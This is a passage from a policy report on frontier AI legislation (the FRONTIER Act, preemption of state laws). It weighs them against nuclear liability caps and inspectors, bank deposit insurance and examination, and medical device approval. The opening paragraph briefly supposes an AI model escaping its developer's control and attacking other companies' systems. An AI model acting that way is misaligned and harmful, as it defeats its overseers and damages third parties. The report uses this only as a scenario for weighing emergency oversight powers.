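There are good reasons to involve a judge. A halt can cost a company a large part of its income, and an administration might use the power against a company it dislikes. A judge would also make officials put their evidence in writing. The main objection is delay. If a model has escaped its developer's control and is attacking other companies' systems, even a fast hearing may be too slow. A judge would also struggle to assess the technical claims alone. Emergency orders without notice, followed by a hearing within days, might meet both sides' concerns.

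Both texts also make one department responsible. An IVO could report, as the FRONTIER Act requires, that a model was about to cause a disaster, and the Secretary could disagree and do nothing. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary in 2026, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

How much relief this gives developers depends on what the government could lawfully do anyway. If the June action was legal, limiting such powers is a valuable concession to developers. If a court would have struck it down, section 8 mostly expands federal power and should count as a burden on developers.

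### November 2026: a floor

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Politico then reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require developers to disclose, and allow audits of, recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors largely without people.

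| Text | What developers would accept | State powers displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | Enforcing almost any AI law, for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, licensed auditors | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, licensed auditors for the largest companies, emergency orders | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
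| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Examination by independent evaluators | Certain state laws, including California's |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | The July duties, wider incident reporting, audits of recursive self-improvement | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

The election also made a federal ceiling on state AI laws more valuable to developers. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states, and Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress. Developers are therefore more likely to face new state laws, and Congress is less likely to block them.

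### The arguments over preemption

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some industry groups opposed it. The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so if California restricts how it trains that model, people in Ohio get California's rule without having voted for it. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks also cross state lines.

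OpenAI proposed a plan it called "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Congress would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then preempt the states. The plan would also strengthen CAISI. OpenAI already had to obey the California law, so it would concede less than it appears to, and it would gain an assurance that states could not add further requirements.

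State legislators can reply that Congress had something to copy only because the states acted first. Congress has not passed a frontier safety law of its own, so a federal ceiling would take the power to update the rules away from the states that have passed such laws and give it to a legislature with no record of doing so. The July bill strengthens this argument because it sets no date on which Congress must revisit the subject.

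Safety groups criticized the June draft's preemption of state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that this did not justify blocking state safeguards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. Bullock agrees that fixing 2026's rules in place is dangerous but thinks opponents underestimate the harm of having no federal law. Without one, he expects the executive branch to deal with each dangerous model case by case, as it did with Fable 5, and federal agencies to lose years in which they could have built expertise.

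Consumer and digital rights groups, including Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, criticised the June draft's preemption, as did the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. Privacy advocates' strongest objection was that the draft could have removed Californians' privacy rules on automated decisions and given them audits for catastrophic risk in exchange, which would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. The July bill addresses much of this by narrowing the preempted subjects and listing privacy law among the powers that states keep, provided those laws put no duties on developers over how they build models.

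### Is a ceiling worth more than it costs?

A developer can compare the extra cost of the federal duties with the expected cost of the state laws it would avoid. Suppose the federal duties cost a company $100 million a year more than the state duties they replace, and a stricter state law would cost it $1 billion a year, perhaps by delaying releases. Preemption is then worth having if the company thinks the chance of facing such a law in a given year is above 10%. The $100 million figure is probably too high. The largest companies covered by the FRONTIER Act each spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so $100 million would be at most about 3% of their yearly spending.

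Emergency orders raise the cost of the deal for developers. If a model earns $1 billion a month, a 45-day halt loses $1.5 billion, so a 5% yearly chance of a halt costs an average of $75 million a year. For the developer to break even, the chance of a strict state law then has to rise to 17.5%. Many developers would probably put the chance higher than that, since California is already preparing compulsory testing.

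OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal plans that combined oversight with preemption, which suggests they think the relief is worth the added duties. They may also care about safety or their reputations. But both companies have said they will accept outside monitoring without relief, and a company that would pay for audits anyway loses little by promising them to Congress. Congress would therefore get little in return for giving such a company a permanent ceiling on regulation.

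The public gets a better deal under the July bill than this suggests, because a promise can lapse and giving assessors a legal right to unredacted records goes well beyond SB 53. A ceiling that lasted only while the audits were running would keep most of that benefit and give developers a reason to help the auditors start quickly.

Trahan's version sets a federal floor, which would displace only weaker state standards. A company that meets the federal standard will usually meet those already, so preemption would spare it little more than some duplicate paperwork. That makes the proposal much closer to an ordinary mandate than a trade. It would still contain some relief if it kept the limits on other federal officials who might halt a model, or the immunity for auditors.

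Supporters of a floor may still have to make concessions to win votes. A floor might meet fewer objections from states and safety groups, but it gives Republicans who want one national rule very little reason to support it. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees in July, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. In the next Congress, Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and too few votes in either chamber to override a presidential veto on their own. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, defended the bill in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office as imperfect but able to pass.

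## Nuclear power: limited liability and resident inspectors

American law limits what reactor owners must pay after an accident, and federal inspectors work at every nuclear plant. People who want to trade liability protection for oversight of AI often cite nuclear power, although the cap came about two decades before the inspectors, and owners must admit the inspectors whether or not they want the cap. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that the nuclear model shows how a liability cap can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, and that it could work for frontier AI labs.

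### Who pays after an accident

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 drew them in by limiting their liability. Private insurers covered the first $60 million of damage, the government promised up to $500 million more, and victims could claim nothing beyond that total. Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry, except for the smallest reactors.

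The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, gives the current figures in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owner of each site must buy $500 million of private insurance, which costs about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If an accident at any site causes more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess. Each pays a "retrospective premium", due only after an accident, of up to about $158 million per reactor. If a court finds that this may not be enough, each owner can owe up to 5% more.

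Suppose an accident causes $20 billion of damage to the public:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the damaged site | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premium | The owners of all 95 reactors, at $158 million each | $15.01 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, at $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion |
| Damage above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | $3.74 billion |

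The company whose reactor failed pays about $166 million, the same as a company whose reactor did not fail. If the court divided the money in proportion to losses, victims would get about 81 cents for each dollar they lost. They might also have to wait, because the law limits how much an owner must pay in one year. When the maximum premium was about $121 million, the NRC put the yearly limit at about $19 million, so full payment would have taken more than six years.

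For large reactors, the last layer is only a promise by Congress to consider whether victims need more help, although writers on AI sometimes describe it as government money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, does this.

In return for the cap, the law has since 1966 made owners give up most of their defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a large release of radiation that does substantial harm outside the plant. The owner can no longer argue that it was careful or that the victim was careless, but the victim still has to prove that the accident caused her injury. The NRC decides whether an accident qualifies, and it has never found that one did.

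Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the worst accident at an American commercial plant, did not qualify. Insurers had $140 million available. They quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The American record therefore shows that the scheme can pay quickly after a modest accident, but not how it would perform if claims approached the cap.

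Congress passed the Act for ten years and has renewed it repeatedly. The latest renewal, in 2024, moved the expiry date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) notes that this required changing only one number. Relief meant to help a new industry get started will have lasted 108 years by then, so an expiry date in an AI bill may also do little to limit how long the relief lasts.

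### What the cap is worth

A cap saves owners the cost of insuring against damage above it, and critics call that saving a hidden subsidy. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. They based this on the premiums that insurers charged for the first layer of coverage and on estimates of a worst-case accident. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the calculation, which reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. For an industry of 100 reactors, the correction lowers the total from $2.2 billion to $230 million a year.

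Even the corrected figure is a guess, because such accidents have hardly ever happened. Estimates of their frequency varied just as widely. In a 1981 study that Trout cites, researchers inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to a 1992 review of actual accidents, the insurers' estimate was closer. A legislature that capped liability for AI catastrophes would have even less evidence, and could not estimate the cap's value to developers within a factor of ten.

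In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld the cap as constitutional in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. People living near two planned plants had argued that it could leave them without full compensation, and a trial judge had agreed, partly because he thought the cap encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court found the cap a rational way to encourage private nuclear power, and noted that victims got an assured fund and the waiver of defences in return. On carelessness, it said that the cap left licensing as strict as before and that an accident could still bankrupt a company. The point about licensing would not apply to AI, which has no licensing process.

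Many courts have also read the Act as overriding the standards of care in state injury law. Klesmith (2026) criticises this reading in *Rethinking Nuclear Liability in the Age of Small Modular Reactors*. Under it, owners get preemption of those state standards as well as a cap on liability.

### Inspectors at every plant

The NRC used to inspect reactors from five regional offices. Inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time at plants and the rest preparing for visits and writing them up, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In June 1974 the government began a trial in which two inspectors lived near the reactors they covered. The commissioners adopted the idea in 1977 and sent resident inspectors to the first 20 sites in 1978. They wanted inspectors to know the plants better, check the owners'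 work independently and respond faster to an accident.

The Three Mile Island accident sped up the existing resident inspector programme, though it slowed recruitment at first. The NRC had wanted 49 inspectors on site by the end of September 1979 but had 40, partly because the accident had drawn staff away. After the accident, the agency planned to place at least one inspector at every operating site, and others at construction sites where a reactor was at least 15% complete. By 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

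Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. According to the NRC, their daily work includes visiting the control room, reading operators' logbooks, watching repairs and tests, and checking that the owner has fixed known problems. They also take safety complaints from employees. To keep them independent, the agency discourages them from socialising with plant staff and reassigns them after at most seven years.

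Resident inspectors' right to be on site comes from a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70. Anyone who holds or applies for a licence must let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspect the relevant records, premises and activities. Reactor owners must also provide inspectors with a rent-free private office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors still have to show identification and follow the security and radiation rules. Employees may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

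A right of access does little if the agency lacks the staff to use it. In March 2026 the NRC was proposing to cut its yearly inspection hours by 40%, according to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026). Officials told Nilsen that the cuts would not affect resident inspectors, but specialists who visit to check security, radiation protection and emergency plans would have less time.

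### The licence, not the cap

Without the liability cap Congress passed in 1957, companies might have built fewer reactors. Any company that built one would still have needed a licence, and would have had to admit inspectors to keep it. The cap may therefore have led to more plants to inspect, but it was not the reason inspectors could enter them. Congress also did not have to offer owners more relief when resident inspectors arrived in 1978.

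The 1957 Act did include some oversight, requiring public hearings on reactor applications and giving an expert safety committee a permanent role in reviewing them. That supports a weaker version of the claimed precedent, in which lawmakers who grant relief can attach safety conditions to the same bill. But those conditions applied to every applicant, whereas Kierans and colleagues suggest a federal certificate that AI companies would seek voluntarily to limit their liability. Nuclear law provides no test of whether companies would seek one.

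The insurance requirement brought in private inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, inspects the sites it insures and can add a surcharge for poor engineering. Its ratings tend to agree with the NRC's findings, which suggests the inspections are more than a formality.

The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a company ignored warnings and INPO took them to the company's board and to the NRC. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs. Owners have a reason to want this kind of policing because any of them may have to pay for another's accident.

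But INPO's power also depends partly on the licence. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to carry property insurance for cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion. The only insurer that sells this insurance is a mutual that the owners control, and it requires its members to join INPO. A company that wants to keep its licence therefore has little choice about letting INPO into its plants.

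### Layered insurance for AI

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a version of the nuclear scheme for frontier AI developers. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so only the developer could be sued. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance.

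Trout's proposal is much less generous to developers than Ball's safe harbor, because it would hold them responsible for a catastrophe even if a customer caused it. The nuclear precedent supports this approach, because Price-Anderson covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage.

One objection is that a cap makes developers less careful. Trout replies that a company can never pay more than it has, so a cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, leaves it with more at stake than before. He also doubts that raising the cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful.

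Insurers will not provide anywhere near $200 billion of cover. In a 2025 paper, Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured. At that rate, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for a reactor. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

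Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would forbid them from using insurance companies they own. He expects this to push them into forming a mutual insurer, as reactor owners did. If they refused, the state could force insurers to form a pool. A single specialised insurer would then have the money and the motive to study the risks and inspect its members. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

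The second nuclear layer would be harder to copy. If five developers had to provide $15 billion between them, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times what an owner owes per reactor. That is nearly a year's spending on AI development for the smallest company facing the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties. Competing developers might also be less willing than electricity companies to show one another their safety problems.

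Insurers may also price the risk badly. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers would struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout replies that they can still charge larger companies more and refuse to cover those without basic protections. In his own survey of past disasters, however, insurers did well with dangers they knew about, such as reactor accidents, but failed to anticipate the September 11 attacks or the business losses from pandemic lockdowns. An AI catastrophe could easily be another danger they fail to anticipate. AI incidents are also much harder to identify than radiation releases, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that disputes could arise over what counts as one.

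Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the state insure losses that no private insurer will cover and charge developers a fee for each training run. The government set its old nuclear indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's power output by a fixed number, so an owner paid no less for running the plant safely. To avoid this problem, Trout would base fees on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the chance of a given disaster and predict how the others would answer. Experts would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group predicted, which in theory rewards honesty as long as most of the other experts are honest.

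Trout prefers this survey to inspecting developers because it is cheaper and exposes fewer secrets. But independent experts would make up most of the panel, and they cannot estimate the danger of a model they have never heard of. The developer knows about the model but has a reason to play down the risk, and one of Trout's safeguards is to ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. A fee based on this survey would work much better if someone outside the company had already seen its systems.

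*Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes closest to proposing an explicit bargain. In return for covering losses above what private insurers can bear, the government could demand security measures, transparency and contributions to the cost. But developers may expect a rescue anyway. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold help from victims or a vital industry after a disaster. If he is right, a formal promise of support is worth less to developers than it seems, and the government can ask for less in exchange.

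### Access without a licence

No American company needs a licence to train an AI model, so a rule like 10 CFR 50.70, which applies to licence holders, would not cover AI labs. Congress could still impose the same duties directly and fine companies that refuse access, as the FRONTIER Act would. The nuclear rule's wording on access would be a useful addition to that bill, because an inspector with the same access as regular employees could open the internal models that researchers use without asking the company to prepare a demonstration.

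A fine is a weaker sanction than the loss of a licence, though, because a rich company can pay it and carry on. With licensing, the regulator also learns of a project before it starts, so the NRC could place inspectors at half-built reactors. The equivalent for AI would be access while a model is still in training.

Compulsory insurance could provide some of this oversight. If companies needed insurance before starting a large training run, the insurer would learn of each run in advance and could insist on inspecting it. But the insurer could also stop a run by refusing to insure it, which would give a private company much of the power of a licensing agency. Trout himself says that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. The inspectors would also report to the insurer, so lawmakers would have to separately require that their findings be shared with the government.

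## Banking: deposit insurance and on-site examination

In American banking, a government agency insures deposits, so the body that pays when a bank fails can also send in inspectors. Congress created the agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), in 1933, after thousands of banks failed and many customers lost their savings. Banks pay the FDIC premiums. If a bank fails, the FDIC repays its depositors up to a limit, generally $250,000 per customer in 2023.

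### The bargain of 1933

Insurance makes deposits cheaper for a bank. Savers who cannot lose their money accept lower interest and have no reason to rush to withdraw it when they hear a bad rumour. If they accept one percentage point less, a bank with $1 billion of insured deposits saves $10 million a year before paying its premiums.

The drawback is that insured depositors have less reason to care what the bank does with their money. Suppose a bank holds $95 million of deposits and $5 million of its owners' money, and makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $20 million. If the bet succeeds, the owners gain $20 million. If it fails, they lose their $5 million and someone else loses the other $15 million. On average the owners gain $7.5 million from a bet whose average return is zero. Uninsured depositors who learned of the bet would leave or ask for more interest. Insured depositors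 have little reason to do either, so the insurer has to watch the bank instead.

Many banks already had federal examiners before they were offered insurance, so for them this was not a trade. A federal office had chartered and supervised national banks since 1863, and since 1913 the Federal Reserve had supervised the state-chartered banks that joined it. State banks outside the Federal Reserve had only state supervisors. They had to accept the FDIC's examiners to get its insurance, so they are the better precedent for AI.

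Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly made home loans, got a separate federal insurer in 1934. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that a state-chartered thrift that took this insurance also came under federal supervision. Most took it. States typically required a thrift to have deposit insurance before it could open, and only nine states ran their own funds, so thrifts elsewhere had little alternative to the federal scheme.

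### What examiners do

Banks send regulators financial reports every quarter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) explains that examiners also visit every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small. They check the reports against the bank's records, review its loans and meet its managers. They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes, and give it an overall score. A poor score raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can stop it from merging with another bank.

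Until the early 1990s, examiners mainly assessed a bank's loans as they stood on one date. Supervisors then began to judge how well each bank managed its risks, because financial products were changing quickly (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, 2016). Dedicated teams follow the largest banks all year, and some examiners work from offices inside the bank.

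An examiner who finds a problem usually starts with a confidential warning, called a "matter requiring attention", and the bank agrees to a timetable for fixing it. If the bank does not fix the problem, the regulator can issue a public order, impose fines, limit the bank's growth or remove its managers. As a last resort, the FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance.

### What happened when the supervisors left

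The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend most of their time on the riskiest banks. An office move in 1983 avoided this problem. The federal agency that oversaw thrifts moved its regional office for Texas and four neighbouring states from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, and only two field supervisors were left to cover almost 500 thrifts. A separate group of examiners mostly kept their jobs, but the number of examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and visits that had taken several days often took less than a day.

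Kandrac and Schlusche compared the federally chartered thrifts in this region with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules. After the move, the region's thrifts put more of their assets into riskier investments such as commercial property and construction. Relative to the other thrifts, the share in these investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average, and by over 7 points by the end of 1985. The average thrift's capital was then only about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half of the extra 7 points would have wiped out that capital.

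The thrifts' published figures showed little sign of trouble. Their reported capital improved relative to other thrifts', but only because they made more use of accounting devices that inflated it. Without these devices, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets. The documents a company writes about itself are therefore least useful when nobody checks them, which is a problem for AI laws that rely on published safety frameworks.

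In early 1986, other regions lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign, and the extra risk-taking stopped. By a rough calculation, the gap in supervision had caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the risk-taking, because thrifts in Arkansas took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such rise in risk-taking.

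The staff who left were supervisors, who could judge what a loan was worth and demand corrections. The examiners who stayed had authority only to check thrifts' books for technical compliance. The episode suggests that the supervisors' judgement mattered a great deal, although the study cannot separate the effect of losing them from the effect of fewer examinations. An AI auditor who may only confirm that a developer followed its own framework would be much more like the examiners.

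### More hours, and tougher examiners

Most AI labs will not face a choice between supervision and none, so the effect of extra supervision also matters. Hirtle and colleagues studied this using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose borders date from 1913. One of the five largest banks in one district may be no bigger than a mid-sized bank in another, yet the top five in each district received at least twice as many hours of supervision as their size and condition would predict.

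The economists matched each top bank with two similar banks elsewhere, using data from 1991 to 2014. The closely supervised banks' share of bad loans was about a quarter lower, and their earnings varied about 40% less. Their profits and growth were no lower. The benefits were largest in downturns, when bank failures do the most harm.

The result on bad loans was only weakly significant. The study also leaves out the largest banks, because there were no similar banks receiving less attention to compare them with. The leading AI developers resemble those banks, since they are also large and have few peers.

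It also matters who examines a bank. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's health. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings the two groups gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of downgrades to a score of 3 or worse, while state examiners gave more upgrades. Under federal examiners, banks reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits. The lower profits probably reflect banks admitting losses they already had, so they do not contradict the finding that supervision costs banks little.

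States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The gap between state and federal ratings was wider where unemployment was high, which suggests that state officials worried about the local economy. Their agencies also had less money and fewer trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

California depends on the AI industry for jobs and tax revenue, which is a reason to be careful about leaving oversight to the state alone. But the FRONTIER Act would give oversight to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business and might face the same pressure.

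Banks can also switch regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide became a thrift, which moved it away from regulators who were questioning its property appraisals and some of its loans. An AI developer that could choose its own auditor could similarly leave one that questioned its practices.

Economists at the Federal Reserve, itself a bank supervisor, wrote or co-wrote all three of these studies. Two of the studies rely on confidential ratings or records of examiners' hours, so outsiders would struggle to repeat them. Still, all three found, using different methods, that closer supervision makes banks more cautious.

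### Silicon Valley Bank: access without timely action

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers then rushed to withdraw their deposits. The Federal Reserve and California's bank regulator had both been examining the bank.

Examiners had found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed. At the time of its collapse, the bank had 31 open warnings from the Federal Reserve, about three times the average for a bank of its size, according to Reuters' *Red flags galore* (2023). Hewlett (2023), who ran the California regulator, testified that examiners had raised concerns about the bank's access to cash from 2021 and about interest rates from 2022. She said the timelines for fixing these problems "were not acceptable". The inspector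 general's review (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) found that supervisors did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022.

In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and did not make it fix known problems quickly enough. It also said that a 2018 law easing bank rules and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards. Some critics of the Federal Reserve thought examiners had spent too much effort on management processes and too little on basic financial risks. The bank's 31 open warnings are consistent with either account, because a bank that receives so many may not know which ones are urgent.

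The review was written in about six weeks, with the benefit of hindsight. Even so, the case shows that examiners can have access to a company, spot its main weaknesses and still fail to prevent a disaster. The FRONTIER Act carries a similar risk because it sets no explicit penalty for declining to follow an auditor's recommendations.

One answer is to make some consequences automatic. Since 1991, federal law has required regulators to restrict a bank as its capital falls below set levels. This limits officials' freedom to wait, though it did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose official capital figures still looked healthy. An AI law would need a different trigger, because no single number measures a model's safety. It could, for example, require a developer to stop using a model internally if a serious finding remained open after 60 days, unless a named official extended the deadline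 in writing.

The failure also complicates the idea that an insurer will be motivated to inspect well, because the Federal Reserve led the federal supervision while the FDIC's insurance fund bore the loss. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditors would have even less to lose from a mistake, since the bill would protect them from most lawsuits. An AI scheme that copied the strength of the 1933 bargain would have the body that pays for catastrophes carry out, or at least direct, the inspections.

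### Why almost every bank joins

A bank that takes deposits from ordinary savers can hardly compete without insurance. Its customers can move their money to an insured bank at no cost, so an uninsured bank would have to pay much more interest to keep them. The law also makes insurance a condition of most bank charters. The appeal of insurance alone therefore doesn't explain why membership is nearly universal.

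Some alternatives to federal deposit insurance have failed. Thrifts in Ohio and Maryland could offer insured accounts without submitting to the federal insurer, but in 1985 depositors' runs led to the collapse of the funds that insured them. If Congress offered AI developers relief in return for federal oversight, a state or private scheme offering similar relief on easier terms could likewise weaken the bargain by letting developers avoid that oversight.

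Wealthy customers care less about deposit insurance. Start-ups kept money at Silicon Valley Bank even though most of its deposits were above the insured limit. Two days after the bank failed, the government announced that it would protect all deposits. Rescues like this make formal insurance less valuable to large firms, because they can expect help they have not paid for. A leading AI developer might likewise expect help from a government that sees it as vital to the economy or national defence, and so value formal protection less.

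### What relief could do the same for AI?

Liability protection is a much weaker incentive to accept oversight than deposit insurance, because a developer can sell its models without that protection. Customers rarely ask whether a developer has a defence against third-party lawsuits, and the protection helps the developer only if something goes wrong.

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue and faces a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion court judgment. Complete immunity would save it an average of $100 million a year. If customers who provide a tenth of its revenue bought only from developers in the scheme, staying out would put $4 billion of sales a year at risk. Relief that affects sales can therefore be worth far more than protection from lawsuits.

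Government purchasing could have this effect if federal agencies and their contractors bought models only from developers that admitted examiners. It would work best on companies that sell a lot to the government. A public guarantee would be closer to deposit insurance. It would repay customers for certain losses caused by a participating developer's models. Businesses would have a reason to prefer participating developers, and other developers would have to join or offer lower prices.

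But a guarantee would bring back the problem that bank examiners are there to solve, since customers would have less reason to choose a careful developer. The government would also be insuring losses it cannot estimate, which private insurers already hesitate to cover. In banking, a bank's deposits limit what the FDIC can owe.

Deposit insurance also offers a way to adjust relief without removing it. A bank with a bad rating pays a higher premium, so poor management costs it money long before it loses its insurance. A liability cap could work similarly. For instance, a developer with good ratings might be liable for up to $1 billion, and one with poor ratings for up to $10 billion. The examiners' ratings would then affect the developer's liability every year, but developers would also have more reason to dispute the ratings or look for a more lenient examiner.

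## Medical devices: premarket approval and the loss of state injury claims

In American medical device law, a company's protection from injury claims depends on how closely the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its product. The FDA reviews a few new devices in depth, and patients then lose most of their rights to sue the manufacturer under state law. Most other new devices get a light review, which leaves those rights mostly intact.

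### Two routes to market

Until 1976, federal law required approval for new drugs but not for new devices. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), Congress acted after several devices failed, most notoriously the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive linked to 16 deaths by mid-1975. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and replacement heart valves in Class III.

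A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer submits its safety studies, a full description of the design and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The FDA approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The agency must weigh benefits against risks, so an approved device can still be dangerous. Under a special procedure, the FDA once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children using it survived.

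The second route, called 510(k) clearance, exists because Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market until the FDA reviewed them. So that their makers would face new competitors, Congress also let companies sell new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court said the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval and 20 hours on each clearance, citing figures from a 1987 congressional hearing.

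In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and gave premarket approval to 32. At the 1987 rate of about 1,200 hours per device, a full review of all the cleared devices would have taken about 3.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,100 people.

The 1976 law also contained a preemption clause, which barred states from imposing on a device any safety "requirement" that was "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements. The clause did not specify whether a "requirement" included the ordinary duty of care that injured people rely on when they sue.

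### Lohr: a light review leaves claims in place

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990 and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982, within two months of hearing about it from the manufacturer, Medtronic. It had warned the company that clearance was not approval and that advertising it as approval would be illegal. When Lohr sued under Florida law, Medtronic argued that the preemption clause blocked her claims.

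The Supreme Court disagreed. Clearance focused on "equivalence, not safety", so a new device could be just as dangerous as the old one it resembled. The FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design, so a Florida jury could find the design negligent without contradicting a federal decision. Federal manufacturing and labelling rules did apply to the lead, but the Court found them too general to displace Lohr's claims because they applied to almost every device.

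### Riegel: a deep review removes them

In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a diseased artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval two years earlier. Its label advised against using it in calcified arteries like Riegel's or inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery.

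He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, label and manufacture. Medtronic would have had a good argument before a jury, since the doctor had gone against the label twice, but it never needed to make that argument because eight of the nine justices held that federal law barred the claims.

The Court reasoned that premarket approval creates federal requirements for a particular device, because the manufacturer must build it almost exactly as the application describes and needs permission for any change that would affect safety. It also treated a state's duty of care as a requirement, because a company that loses a negligence case has broken a legal duty. If a New York jury decided that a careful company would have designed the catheter differently, New York law would require a different product from the one the FDA had approved.

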